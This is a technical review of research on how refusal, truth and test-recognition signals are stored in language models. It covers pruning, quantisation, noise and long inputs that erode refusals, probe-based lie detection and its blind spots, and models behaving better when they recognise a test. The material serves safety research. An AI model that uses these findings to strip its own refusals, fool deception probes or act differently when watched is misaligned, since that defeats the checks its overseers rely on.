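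INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models tested, which had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, it left MMLU accuracy unchanged and raised over-refusal by about one percentage point. But lowering d only makes refusal harder to find along one kind of direction. Brugere and colleagues say that refusal must then depend on some other structure, and that structure could be a single channel.

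Coalson and Hong optimise each direction to have the strongest effect on refusal, instead of using the difference between averages. Applying that kind of search to a model trained with INSEP would be a much better test of whether refusal has become redundant or just harder to find. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried it.

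## Refusal under pruning, low precision, noise and long inputs

Most removal experiments use plainly harmful requests and test models under good conditions. Deployed models often run under worse conditions, because operators compress them to save memory or give them very long documents. As the two-channel example showed, the loss of a channel may go unnoticed until a request is borderline or operating conditions impair the network.

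Borderline decisions tend to fail first. *On Low-Bit Quantization Errors in Speaker Verification* (2026) studied networks that judge whether two recordings come from the same speaker. With only 2 bits for each weight, one network changed its answer for the worse on 24% of the pairs closest to its decision threshold, but rarely on clear ones. The measured damage therefore depends on how many borderline cases a test contains. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which compressed a small decision-making network, 4% of items from familiar tasks were near the threshold, compared with 59% of items from public test sets.

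Researchers also have to measure general ability alongside refusal, because a model that can no longer write sensible text cannot refuse either.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) used it to find the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks, then removed those that mattered mainly for refusals. Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the share of harmful requests it answered from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests, originally 58%, stayed above 50%. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks, which are independent directions in a weight matrix's output, had a similar effect.

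Refusal failed before capability here because Wei and colleagues chose which weights to remove in order to produce that result. Their random control better represents ordinary strain. When they removed 10% of the weights at random, accuracy fell below 50% and refusal weakened noticeably along with it.

The 3% figure does not show how many refusal channels there are, though it is often taken to show that refusal is fragile. Wei and colleagues removed about 200 million weights at once, which is 3% of a model this size and enough to contain many channels.

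### Fewer bits for each weight

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits than the usual 16. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, so the network computes with slightly inaccurate weights. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 quantised versions of six small models with the least compressed version of each.

In one common family of formats, refusal changed gradually as precision fell. No model's refusal rate moved by more than 3 percentage points at 4 to 8 bits, but the largest change was 8 points at 3 bits and 16 at 2 bits. Two other methods, AWQ and GPTQ, also use 4 bits but choose the rounded values using sample text. AWQ changed refusal rates by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51, so the number of bits is a poor measure of how much a format will affect refusal.

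Refusal often dropped before output quality did. In ten of the 45 versions, refusal fell by 11 to 68 points while a score for output quality fell by at most about 2 points. The largest drop in refusal was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model; the score measures how closely a response resembles a reference text, which is an imperfect measure of capability.

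Kadadekar also computed the refusal direction in 17 models, some original and some quantised. In every quantised model, the direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with that of the original, even when the model had lost most of its refusals. Halving the strength of the refusal signal without changing its direction would leave the similarity at 1, so this measurement cannot detect a loss of margin.

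### Rounding errors that increase refusal

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that 4-bit rounding can also make a model refuse more. Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of requests written to get around refusal, while its 4-bit version fulfilled 34.8%. The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction. Once a reply had begun to comply, its 4-bit version continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Kaya's own reading of a sample gave a larger but much less certain increase of 19.4 points.

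To find out whether any error of this size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random ones. Six such versions of each model differed from the original by an average of 0.4 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. Kaya then scaled the real error, using the weights

W' = W + aE

where W is the original weights, E is the rounding error and a is its scale. Behaviour changed almost in proportion to a, with no threshold, and reversing the error (a = −1) moved both estimates the other way. At a = ½, Llama already fulfilled 5.8 points fewer requests, although the probabilities it gave to ordinary text had hardly changed.

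Quantisation can therefore strengthen some signals as well as weaken others. If a quantised model refuses as often as before, its particular rounding error may have strengthened refusal, so the model may not be near its operational limit.

This may explain why audits of the same model disagree. Refusal fell by 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B and by 21 points in the GPTQ version. Kaya's AWQ version showed no clear change, and Kaya's GPTQ version refused more. The prompts also differed, so the rounding may not account for the whole gap between the audits.

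Averages over several models can hide how much quantization changes refusal in each one. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models refused an average of 18.6% of safe requests at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

### Fewer bits for the stored text

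As a transformer generates text, it stores vectors for every earlier token in a key-value cache, where its attention heads can look them up. When inputs are long, this cache can take up more memory than any other part of the system, so operators often quantise it too. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested the effect on eleven models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, measuring the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance.

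| Model | Refusals lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% at 4 bits | 1,803 times normal at 6 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% at 4 bits | 1.03 times normal at 4 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% at 3 bits, 58.1% at 2 bits | Clearly worse at 3 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 bits | Collapses at 2 bits |

Gemma's refusals collapsed when precision dropped by a single bit, while Mixtral-8x7B's fell gradually (10.2% lost at 4 bits) and then collapsed at 2 bits. Mistral lost refusals while its predictions were almost as good as before, but Llama's predictions got worse before its refusals did. Xu and colleagues describe the loss of refusal as silent, which fits Mistral but not Qwen. An operator would notice Qwen's decline, because its score on an instruction-following test had already fallen from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits.

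They attribute the differences to a few entries in the stored vectors being much larger than the rest. If all the entries share one scale with a range of 30, 4 bits divide it into 15 steps of size 2, so an entry of 0.8 rounds to zero. If the refusal signal is in the small entries, it is lost. In support of this, giving each group of 64 entries its own scale reduced Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%.

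Redundancy would not necessarily protect a model's refusals against rounding. If two refusal channels both depend on small entries, the same rounding erases both. A model can still refuse when an ablation test removes either channel alone, yet lose both channels to rounding.

### Noise in the activations

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added random numbers to the activations throughout several models while the models responded to harmful requests. A separate classifier then marked the replies as safe or unsafe. The table gives the average share of unsafe replies over twelve runs for four of the models.

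| Model | No noise | Lowest noise tested | Highest noise tested | Highest noise relative to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 7% | 26% | 4 times |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 5% | 32% | 1.5 times |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 31% | 1.36 times |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 3% | 16% | 1.11 times |

When noise is measured from zero, the rise in Llama-3.1's unsafe replies looks more like a threshold effect than a gradual change. A large initial increase in noise had almost no effect, and most of the change occurred as the noise then rose by about a third. Unsafe replies rose steadily across the levels tested, but Shahani and Scheutz had chosen levels high enough to change the result and low enough to keep the text readable.

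Qwen2.5-7B went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty replies, so it lost its general capability no later than it lost its ability to refuse. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning integrated refusal more deeply into this model, but they did not test that explanation.

They also report that reasoning remains largely intact under noise, which would make refusal unusually fragile, but their figures do not clearly support this. They tested reasoning in a different model, a version of Llama-3.1 8B that another developer had retrained for reasoning and that rarely refused even without noise. It solved 4 of 15 hard mathematics problems without noise and an average of 1.8 at the lowest noise level used for the ordinary Llama-3.1. At that level, the ordinary model's unsafe replies rose only from 1% to 2%. Reasoning therefore seems to have deteriorated before refusal,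 although the very long mathematics answers gave the noise many more chances to cause a mistake.

### Removing experts

A mixture-of-experts model, such as Sarvam-30B, sends each token through a few experts. An operator can make it faster by using fewer experts per token. In *SafeStart* (2026), keeping about two thirds of the selected experts made six models generate text 15% to 28% faster when they handled eight requests at once. *SafeStart* warns that refusal may break without any change in accuracy, because earlier studies found that refusal depends on a few experts and on the routers that choose them.

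Reducing the number of experts a model uses can change refusal suddenly, even if refusal is widely distributed. If a model normally uses eight experts and one that supports refusal usually ranks sixth, dropping the two lowest-ranked experts may have little effect on refusal, but dropping a third removes that expert's entire contribution.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) compared steering a whole layer with steering only its experts in three models. Steering only the experts recovered 54% of the whole-layer effect on average, and they conclude that refusal is distributed unevenly across the components. The rest of the effect suggests that other parts of the layer also contribute to refusal, but it does not show that those parts could produce a refusal without the experts.

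### Long inputs

A long input can weaken refusal in two ways. The harmful part becomes a smaller share of the text, which weakens the signal, and the length itself may make the network less reliable. *LongGuard* (2026) separated these effects in guard models, which check text for harmful content on behalf of another system. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe texts the guards detected fell by 50 percentage points on average, while their accuracy on safe texts fell by only about 1 point.

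When the researchers surrounded one unsafe passage with harmless text, detection fell from about 76% to 25%. When they repeated the unsafe passage to fill the same length, it fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution rather than input length. A guard that misses a diluted passage may have every channel intact but receive too weak a signal.

Chat models vary more. *LongSafety* (2025) found that the share of safe responses declined steadily with input length in Llama 3.1 models. In GPT-4o, it dropped sharply once the input included 500 words of context, then stayed nearly flat. The shorter contexts consisted of the paragraphs most relevant to the safety issue, so the content of the added text, rather than its length, may have caused the initial drop.

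*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested models acting as agents and found that refusal rates changed unpredictably as inputs grew longer, and sometimes rose. Performance on ordinary tasks declined more consistently, and had dropped sharply by the time inputs reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models designed to accept more than a million.

Long inputs do not seem to make the effect of low precision on refusal much worse. Xu and colleagues added between 512 and 8,192 tokens of filler before the request and found no systematic increase in lost refusals. Conversations with several turns had a less consistent effect. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals in conversations that gradually pressed it to comply, but Mistral lost none.

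### Why a curve does not count channels

Whether refusal declines gradually or collapses depends partly on how much the test requests vary. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is at least 2, and four equally common kinds of harmful request produce signals of 5, 6, 7 and 8. If a stress such as pruning or noise removes 60% of the signal, the model still refuses all four. The refusal rate then falls fairly gradually, to 75% at a 65% loss, 50% at a 70% loss, 25% at a 75% loss and zero at an 80% loss. If every request produced a signal of 6, refusal would collapse from 100% to zero as the loss passed two thirds.

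As with graded removal, the curve is the same whether one channel carries the whole signal or two channels carry half each.

Recording capability as well as refusal does not show how many channels refusal has. In both networks, refusal will outlast a general ability that fails when strain has removed half of that ability's own signal, but it will fail before an ability that lasts until 90% is gone. The comparison shows only which behaviour has the larger margin under that strain.

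### A two-by-two test

To tell the networks apart, an experimenter has to test each one with a channel intact and with it removed, under both normal and strained conditions. The table shows the share of the same four kinds of request that three networks refuse when strain removes 60% of the signal. In each network, the experimenter removes a component c, and another channel carries whatever part of the signal c does not.

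| Condition | c carries nothing | c carries half | c carries a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| c intact, normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| c removed, normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| c intact, strained | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| c removed, strained | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Other channel removed, normal | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Neither removing c nor applying strain reveals any difference between the networks, but doing both does. The interaction measures how much more damage the removal does under strain:

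interaction = (removed, strained − intact, strained) − (removed, normal − intact, normal)

The interaction is 0 when c carries nothing, −100 points when c carries half and −50 points when c carries a fifth. A negative interaction means that c contributed to refusal even though it seemed unnecessary.

This is still not proof of redundancy, because in the last network c adds to the margin but is too weak to produce a refusal by itself. The final row of the table shows what happens when the other channel is removed instead. Only the network with two equal channels still refuses, so only that network is redundant.

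The strain also has to use up most of the margin, but not all of it. At 80%, every network in the table stops refusing whether or not c is present, so the interaction is zero in all three. An experimenter should first find the level at which the intact model begins to fail, then test just below it.

The result also depends on whether an experimenter measures the raw signal or the refusal rate. For a request with a signal of 6, removing half the signal lowers it by 3 under normal conditions but by only 1.2 under strain. Strain reduces the effect on the raw signal but increases the effect on the refusal rate, so an experimenter who records only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion.

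Kaya's results suggest further precautions. Even 8-bit rounding, which barely affected the overall rates, changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts. The experimenter should therefore test all four conditions on the same large set of prompts, and the strain should include several random errors of equal size. The usual control, removing a comparable component unrelated to refusal, must be repeated under the same strain. The experimenter should also record capability and refusals of harmless requests in every condition.

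The quantisation, noise and long-input experiments above strained models that still had all their refusal channels, and most ablation studies removed channels under normal conditions. Neither kind tested a network that was both missing a channel and under strain, which is the condition that matters most. Wei and colleagues came close in one respect, by combining the removal of weights with other attempts to defeat refusal. Removing less than 1% of the weights was then enough to severely weaken refusal, while more had to be removed for ordinary requests. But those attempts were deliberate pressure rather than ordinary strain, and a single channel with some of its weights missing would give the same pattern.

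Among studies of ordinary strain, Xu and colleagues' work on Qwen-2.5-7B comes closest to the two-by-two test. They reduced the precision of the cache in one sensitive layer, in the whole network, and in the whole network except two sensitive layers. The table shows the share of refusals lost in each case.

| | Sensitive layers at full precision | Sensitive layers at low precision |
|---|---|---|
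| Other layers at full precision | 0% | 68.8% |
| Other layers at low precision | 1.9% | 90.3% |

Almost all the damage came from the sensitive layers, and the rest of the network could not make up for it. These layers are probably necessary for much more than refusal, since Qwen's general abilities suffered badly. The interaction means little, because the 68.8% comes from a single layer at 3 bits and a different set of prompts, while the other measured figures are for 4 bits. Low precision can also cause spoofing, so it does not remove a channel cleanly.

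Xu and colleagues reduced the precision of each layer of Yi-1.5-9B separately, and for 33 of the 48 layers this ended more than 10% of refusals. They describe safety in this model as broadly distributed, but in a redundant network, damage to any one layer should have little effect. Yi's refusals seem instead to depend on many layers at once, so there are more layers where damage can make them fail.

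## Truth and deception signals: how many directions must be erased

Unlike a failure to refuse, a lie may not be visible in what a model writes, so researchers try to detect truth and deception in the model's activations. These signals often stay readable after researchers erase one direction, which may reflect redundancy. However, the number of directions they must erase depends on the erasure method and is a poor guide to how many channels the model uses.

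### Reading a signal with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier that reads an activation h along one direction w:

score = w·h + b

To build a probe for truth, a researcher records activations on statements labelled true or false, then adjusts w and the constant b until true statements mostly score above zero and false ones below it. A simpler probe sets w to the difference between the average activations on true and false statements. Researchers compute the refusal direction with the same difference-of-averages method.

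Most studies report a probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

As with refusal, a probe may read a signal that the model does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) checks whether the model uses a signal with an interchange test in Llama-2-7B, which can predict the decade of a person's birth. The test replaces one person's value along the probe's direction with another's. If the model uses that direction, the predicted decade should move towards the second person's. The paper warns that training probes without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, tends to produce directions that fail this test.

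*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to separate what a probe can read from what the model uses. Removing features that matched only the probe's direction shifted the probe's reading by 0.24 in relative terms, while removing features shared by the probe and the model's answer shifted it by 0.05. Yet removing the shared features was what flipped the model's answers, mostly from "true" to "false".

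### Erasing a signal in rounds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the component along the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and stop when no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

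Each new direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. At first, a linear probe could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. The researchers concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions encode gender. Even after those rounds, a small neural network could recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, because INLP removes only the information a linear probe can detect.

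A single signal can take many rounds to erase because the best direction for reading it is often not the direction in which it is stored. Suppose the average activation is (5, 0) higher on true statements than on false ones, so only the first entry carries the signal. The second entry contains noise that also affects the first. An accurate probe subtracts some of this noise, so it might read along (0.8, −0.6). Ablating this direction leaves a difference of (1.8, 2.4), which a second probe will find. INLP needs two rounds here, although erasing the first entry would have been enough. In a network whose activations have thousands of entries, the remainders can last for many rounds.

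The gender result seems to be partly of this kind. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed one direction, based on the difference between averages. This hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP had, and it disturbed other relationships between words less.

### Erasing it in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear erasure is complete, meaning that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average activation. The result applies when performance is measured with convex losses, which include the usual training objectives for probes. A linear probe's average score on a class equals its score on the class's average activation, so if these averages coincide, the probe's average score is the same for every class.

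Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a property with two labels, the formula reduces to

h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·δ] δ

where μ is the overall average activation, δ is the difference between the class averages and w is the most accurate direction for reading the property, after allowing for noise. LEACE reads along w but subtracts along δ. In the example above, w = (0.8, −0.6) and δ = (5, 0), so the difference between the classes falls from (5, 0) to zero in one step, and the second entry does not change at all.

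Belrose and colleagues compared the methods by erasing part-of-speech information (18 labels, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of this information readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

That 17 is one less than the number of labels, so it isn't a count of channels either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a property with two labels, LEACE removes at most one direction in activations rescaled to vary equally in every direction. This holds whether one attention head writes the signal or ten do.

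*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when true and false statements have the same average score. Suppose a probe scores three false statements 0, 0 and 3, and three true ones 1, 1 and 1. Both averages are 1, but the true statement scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A study that erases with LEACE and then reports AUROC can therefore find a signal even though the erasure worked as designed.

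### Comparing behaviour before and after

Whether a model uses a property is a separate question. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to answer it in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing the property and measuring how much the model's behaviour changed. They used INLP to erase the property from BERT's final activations, just before it predicts a word, and erased the same number of random directions as a control. In this experiment the original word was visible in the input, so the intact model predicted it correctly 94% of the time.

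| Property erased | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily read where phrases begin, but erasing this information did no harm, so the last step of the model apparently does not need it. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than erasing random directions. This control matters in the last row because BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing any 738 directions destroys most of the information in them, whatever those directions represent.

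As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed much more than the property itself.

The choice of eraser can also change where a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. They then erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a cruder method that also equalises the averages. Random erasure left it at 0.69. Using only the cruder method would have led to an overestimate of how much the model relies on parts of speech.

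Erased information can also become readable again in later layers. After Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. This resembles self-repair, but it could happen without a second channel. INLP leaves information that a linear probe cannot read, and a later layer can make that information linearly readable again. Elazar and colleagues also left the activations at BERT's special marker tokens unchanged, so later layers could have drawn on those.

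### Truth in two dimensions

Early work on truth looked for a single direction, and ran into trouble with negation. Probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" often failed on statements such as "Paris is not in Germany". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. One separates true from false statements generally. The other does so for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. In simplified form, the activations are:

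| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statement | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated statement | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn the diagonal direction, which adds the two entries. This separates true affirmative statements from false ones, with sums of 2 and −2, but gives 0 for every negated statement. A probe trained on both kinds will learn to use the first entry, which separates true from false in both.

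After the first entry is erased, a linear probe trained on an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements cannot read truth, because the second entry averages zero for both true and false statements. But a probe trained only on affirmative statements can still read truth perfectly from the second entry. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can likewise be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable among nurses.

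Bürger and colleagues claimed only that models represent truth in at least two dimensions. They did not intervene on either direction, so their work shows that a probe can read truth from these directions but not whether the model uses them.

### Whether a probe for one kind of lie detects others

More recent studies have tested many more kinds of truth and lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. They also built two datasets of lies. In the sycophantic dataset, the model drops its own answer to a science or mathematics question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the model is instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie.

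Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also worked on the other four, but their AUROC was only around 0.55 on the two datasets of lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This is well below 0.5, which means the probe ranked them backwards, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

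A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside directions specific to particular kinds of truth, even though probes trained on one kind of data often miss the general direction.

Safety and instruction training seems to widen the gap. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all but the ethical one) detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions.

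The angle between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to whether they read the same thing. Suppose the second entry of an activation hardly varies. Probes along (1, 10) and (1, −10) then give nearly identical scores, although their cosine similarity is −0.98. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

similarity = (w₁ᵀΣw₂) / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

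where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Good transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about geography detected its lies about science and history perfectly. But the lies on all three subjects came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as *Rift* acknowledges.

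*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also found that, across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Using the single probe that worked best across all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while using the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

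Some of these probes may not measure deception by the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts. It notes that many so-called deception probes are trained on examples that only teach them to spot lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the records of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. Because GLM was only reading what Gemini had done, the probe must have detected deception in the text rather than an intention by GLM to deceive.

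Even that probe missed many cases. With the threshold set to falsely flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

### Eighteen directions or one

Ying and colleagues also used both erasure methods on truth, which allows a direct comparison. They first ran INLP on all the datasets together to find general directions, then on smaller groups of datasets, and finally on each dataset separately. For empirical statements, this produced five directions shared with every dataset, three shared with the definitional, logical and fictional statements, six shared with the definitional and fictional ones, and four specific to empirical statements. The first general direction alone classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset.

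That makes 18 orthogonal directions for reading one kind of truth. Yet LEACE, which needs to erase only one direction for a property with two labels, reduced probes on the erased kind of statement to chance. Probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, so the average difference between true and false statements must point in different directions for different kinds of statement. This finding is more informative than the count of 18 directions.

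It also gives an upper limit on the number of directions that must be erased. Each of the seven datasets that Ying and colleagues built has one difference between its true and false (or honest and dishonest) averages. Removing the space spanned by those seven differences would make the averages equal within every dataset, so erasing seven directions would be enough to defeat linear probes on all of them. The limit depends on how many kinds of statement a researcher includes, and does not measure how many pathways lead from truth to the model's answers. The same caution applies to the number of rounds in experiments like *Caught in the Act* (2025), which applied INLP to deceptive arguments from six models in the Qwen 2.5 family.

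To find out which directions affect behaviour, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Steering along directions for specific kinds of truth raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which changes the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not used by the model itself. The effects are small, and because the experiment added directions without removing any, it could not show whether one can replace another.

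### When behaviour survives an erasure

If a model's behaviour doesn't change after an ablation, the removal may just have been incomplete. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the researchers removed one truth direction, but a probe still classified statements as true or false as accurately as before. They therefore drew no conclusion from the unchanged behaviour.

Removing more directions (two, four or eight) reduced decodability to about 0.6 at layer 32, but it stayed between 0.91 and 1.00 at layer 24. Even at layer 32, the researchers did not consider the erasure reliable enough to interpret the behaviour.

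An erasure can also look more successful than it is. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied the ways a model fails on medical questions. Removing three of 4,096 directions cut a probe's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them, but by only 0.2 percentage points on separate data. The three directions were overfitted to the first sample. Steering along them also did not reliably change the model's answers.

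To show redundancy convincingly, an experiment would therefore first need to erase the signal until probes perform at chance on new data for every kind of statement tested. If the model's behaviour still depended on truth, the signal would have to be reaching the output in a form the probes cannot detect, or by a route that bypasses the erased activations.

### Hundreds of steering vectors for one behaviour

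A 2024 experiment found what looks like the most extreme redundancy. The experimenter began with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code when added at layer 8. They then trained more vectors, one at a time, to produce the same activations at layer 16, with each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, in a space that has room for only 2,048 orthogonal directions.

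One explanation is that the model keeps many directions for common ideas such as code, so that it can use whichever interferes least with whatever else it must represent. If so, rarer behaviours should have fewer vectors. The experimenter at first thought they did, but a closer look at the outputs suggested that answering like an alien and posing science problems, two unrelated behaviours, also had about 800 each. Such similar totals for such different behaviours suggest that the number depends more on the search than on the model.

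Another explanation is that all the vectors contain a little of one effective direction, d. If n orthogonal vectors all have the same cosine similarity c with d, geometry requires

n × c² ≤ 1

For 800 vectors, c can be at most 0.035, which is small, but the new vectors were longer than the original, with a length of about 20 instead of 7. Each could therefore contain up to 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 of d, as much as the original would contain with a cosine similarity of 0.1. When the experimenter shortened some of the new vectors to a length of 7, they stopped producing code, as this account predicts.

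The average of 20 of the vectors produced no code until the experimenter scaled it back up to the length of a single vector. Averaging cancels most of what the vectors do not share but keeps the same amount of d, so the average should have worked without rescaling if only the component along d mattered. The effect of a vector must therefore depend on more than that component, which is unsurprising given the eight nonlinear layers between the steering and the target.

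Those layers also allow orthogonal inputs to produce nearly the same output. A follow-up analysis found that different code vectors led to very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. The vectors were trained to produce this similarity, but it still means that their effects have largely merged by that layer. They are better described as different ways of reaching one later state than as 800 separate pathways. Similarly, different steering vectors for refusal act through the same components.

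The model may also never use most of these vectors. Their unusual length suggests that they push activations outside the normal range, although they did work on prompts other than the training prompt. The experimenter proposed a simple check: let the model write code without steering and see whether any of the 800 directions are strongly active.

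## Recognition of tests in Claude and in open models

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Developers rely on such tests to decide whether to release a model, so a good result can mislead them. Evaluation awareness is a model's internal representation that someone is testing it, whether or not its output mentions this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's output mentioned tests so often.

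Redundancy makes refusal safer, but it makes test recognition harder to suppress. If a second channel encodes that the model is being tested, the model may still behave as it does in tests after evaluators have suppressed the first.

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, evaluators cannot rely on discarding the responses that mention one. Anthropic has therefore tried to suppress this recognition inside its Claude models and then repeated the tests. It reports the results in the system cards it publishes with new models.

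### Subtracting a vector

Anthropic starts with a vector v that seems related to tests and subtracts a fixed multiple of it from the activations:

h' = h − αv

This is steering in the negative direction, which Anthropic calls inhibition. Unlike directional ablation, it subtracts the same amount however strong the signal is, so part of a strong signal can remain. It can also push a weak signal below zero, which later layers may treat as a sign that the situation is definitely real.

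Suppose a model treats a situation as a test when its test signals add up to at least 2.

| Intervention | One channel | Two channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, recognises the test | 3 + 3 = 6, recognises the test |
| Set the first channel to zero | 0, does not | 0 + 3 = 3, recognises the test |
| Subtract 3 from the first channel | 3, recognises the test | 0 + 3 = 3, recognises the test |
| Subtract 5 from the first channel | 1, does not | −2 + 3 = 1, does not |

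Setting the channel to zero distinguishes the two models, but subtraction gives the same result in both. If awareness survives inhibition, the subtraction may have been too weak, and if it disappears, a second channel may still be working but outweighed. Inhibition is therefore more useful for finding out whether recognising a test affects behaviour than for counting the channels that carry the recognition.

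### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the first of these experiments. The model mentioned tests more often as training went on. To see what had changed inside it, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. Several features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most on tests of misaligned behaviour. For one set of tests, Anthropic measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks could not have affected the measurements.

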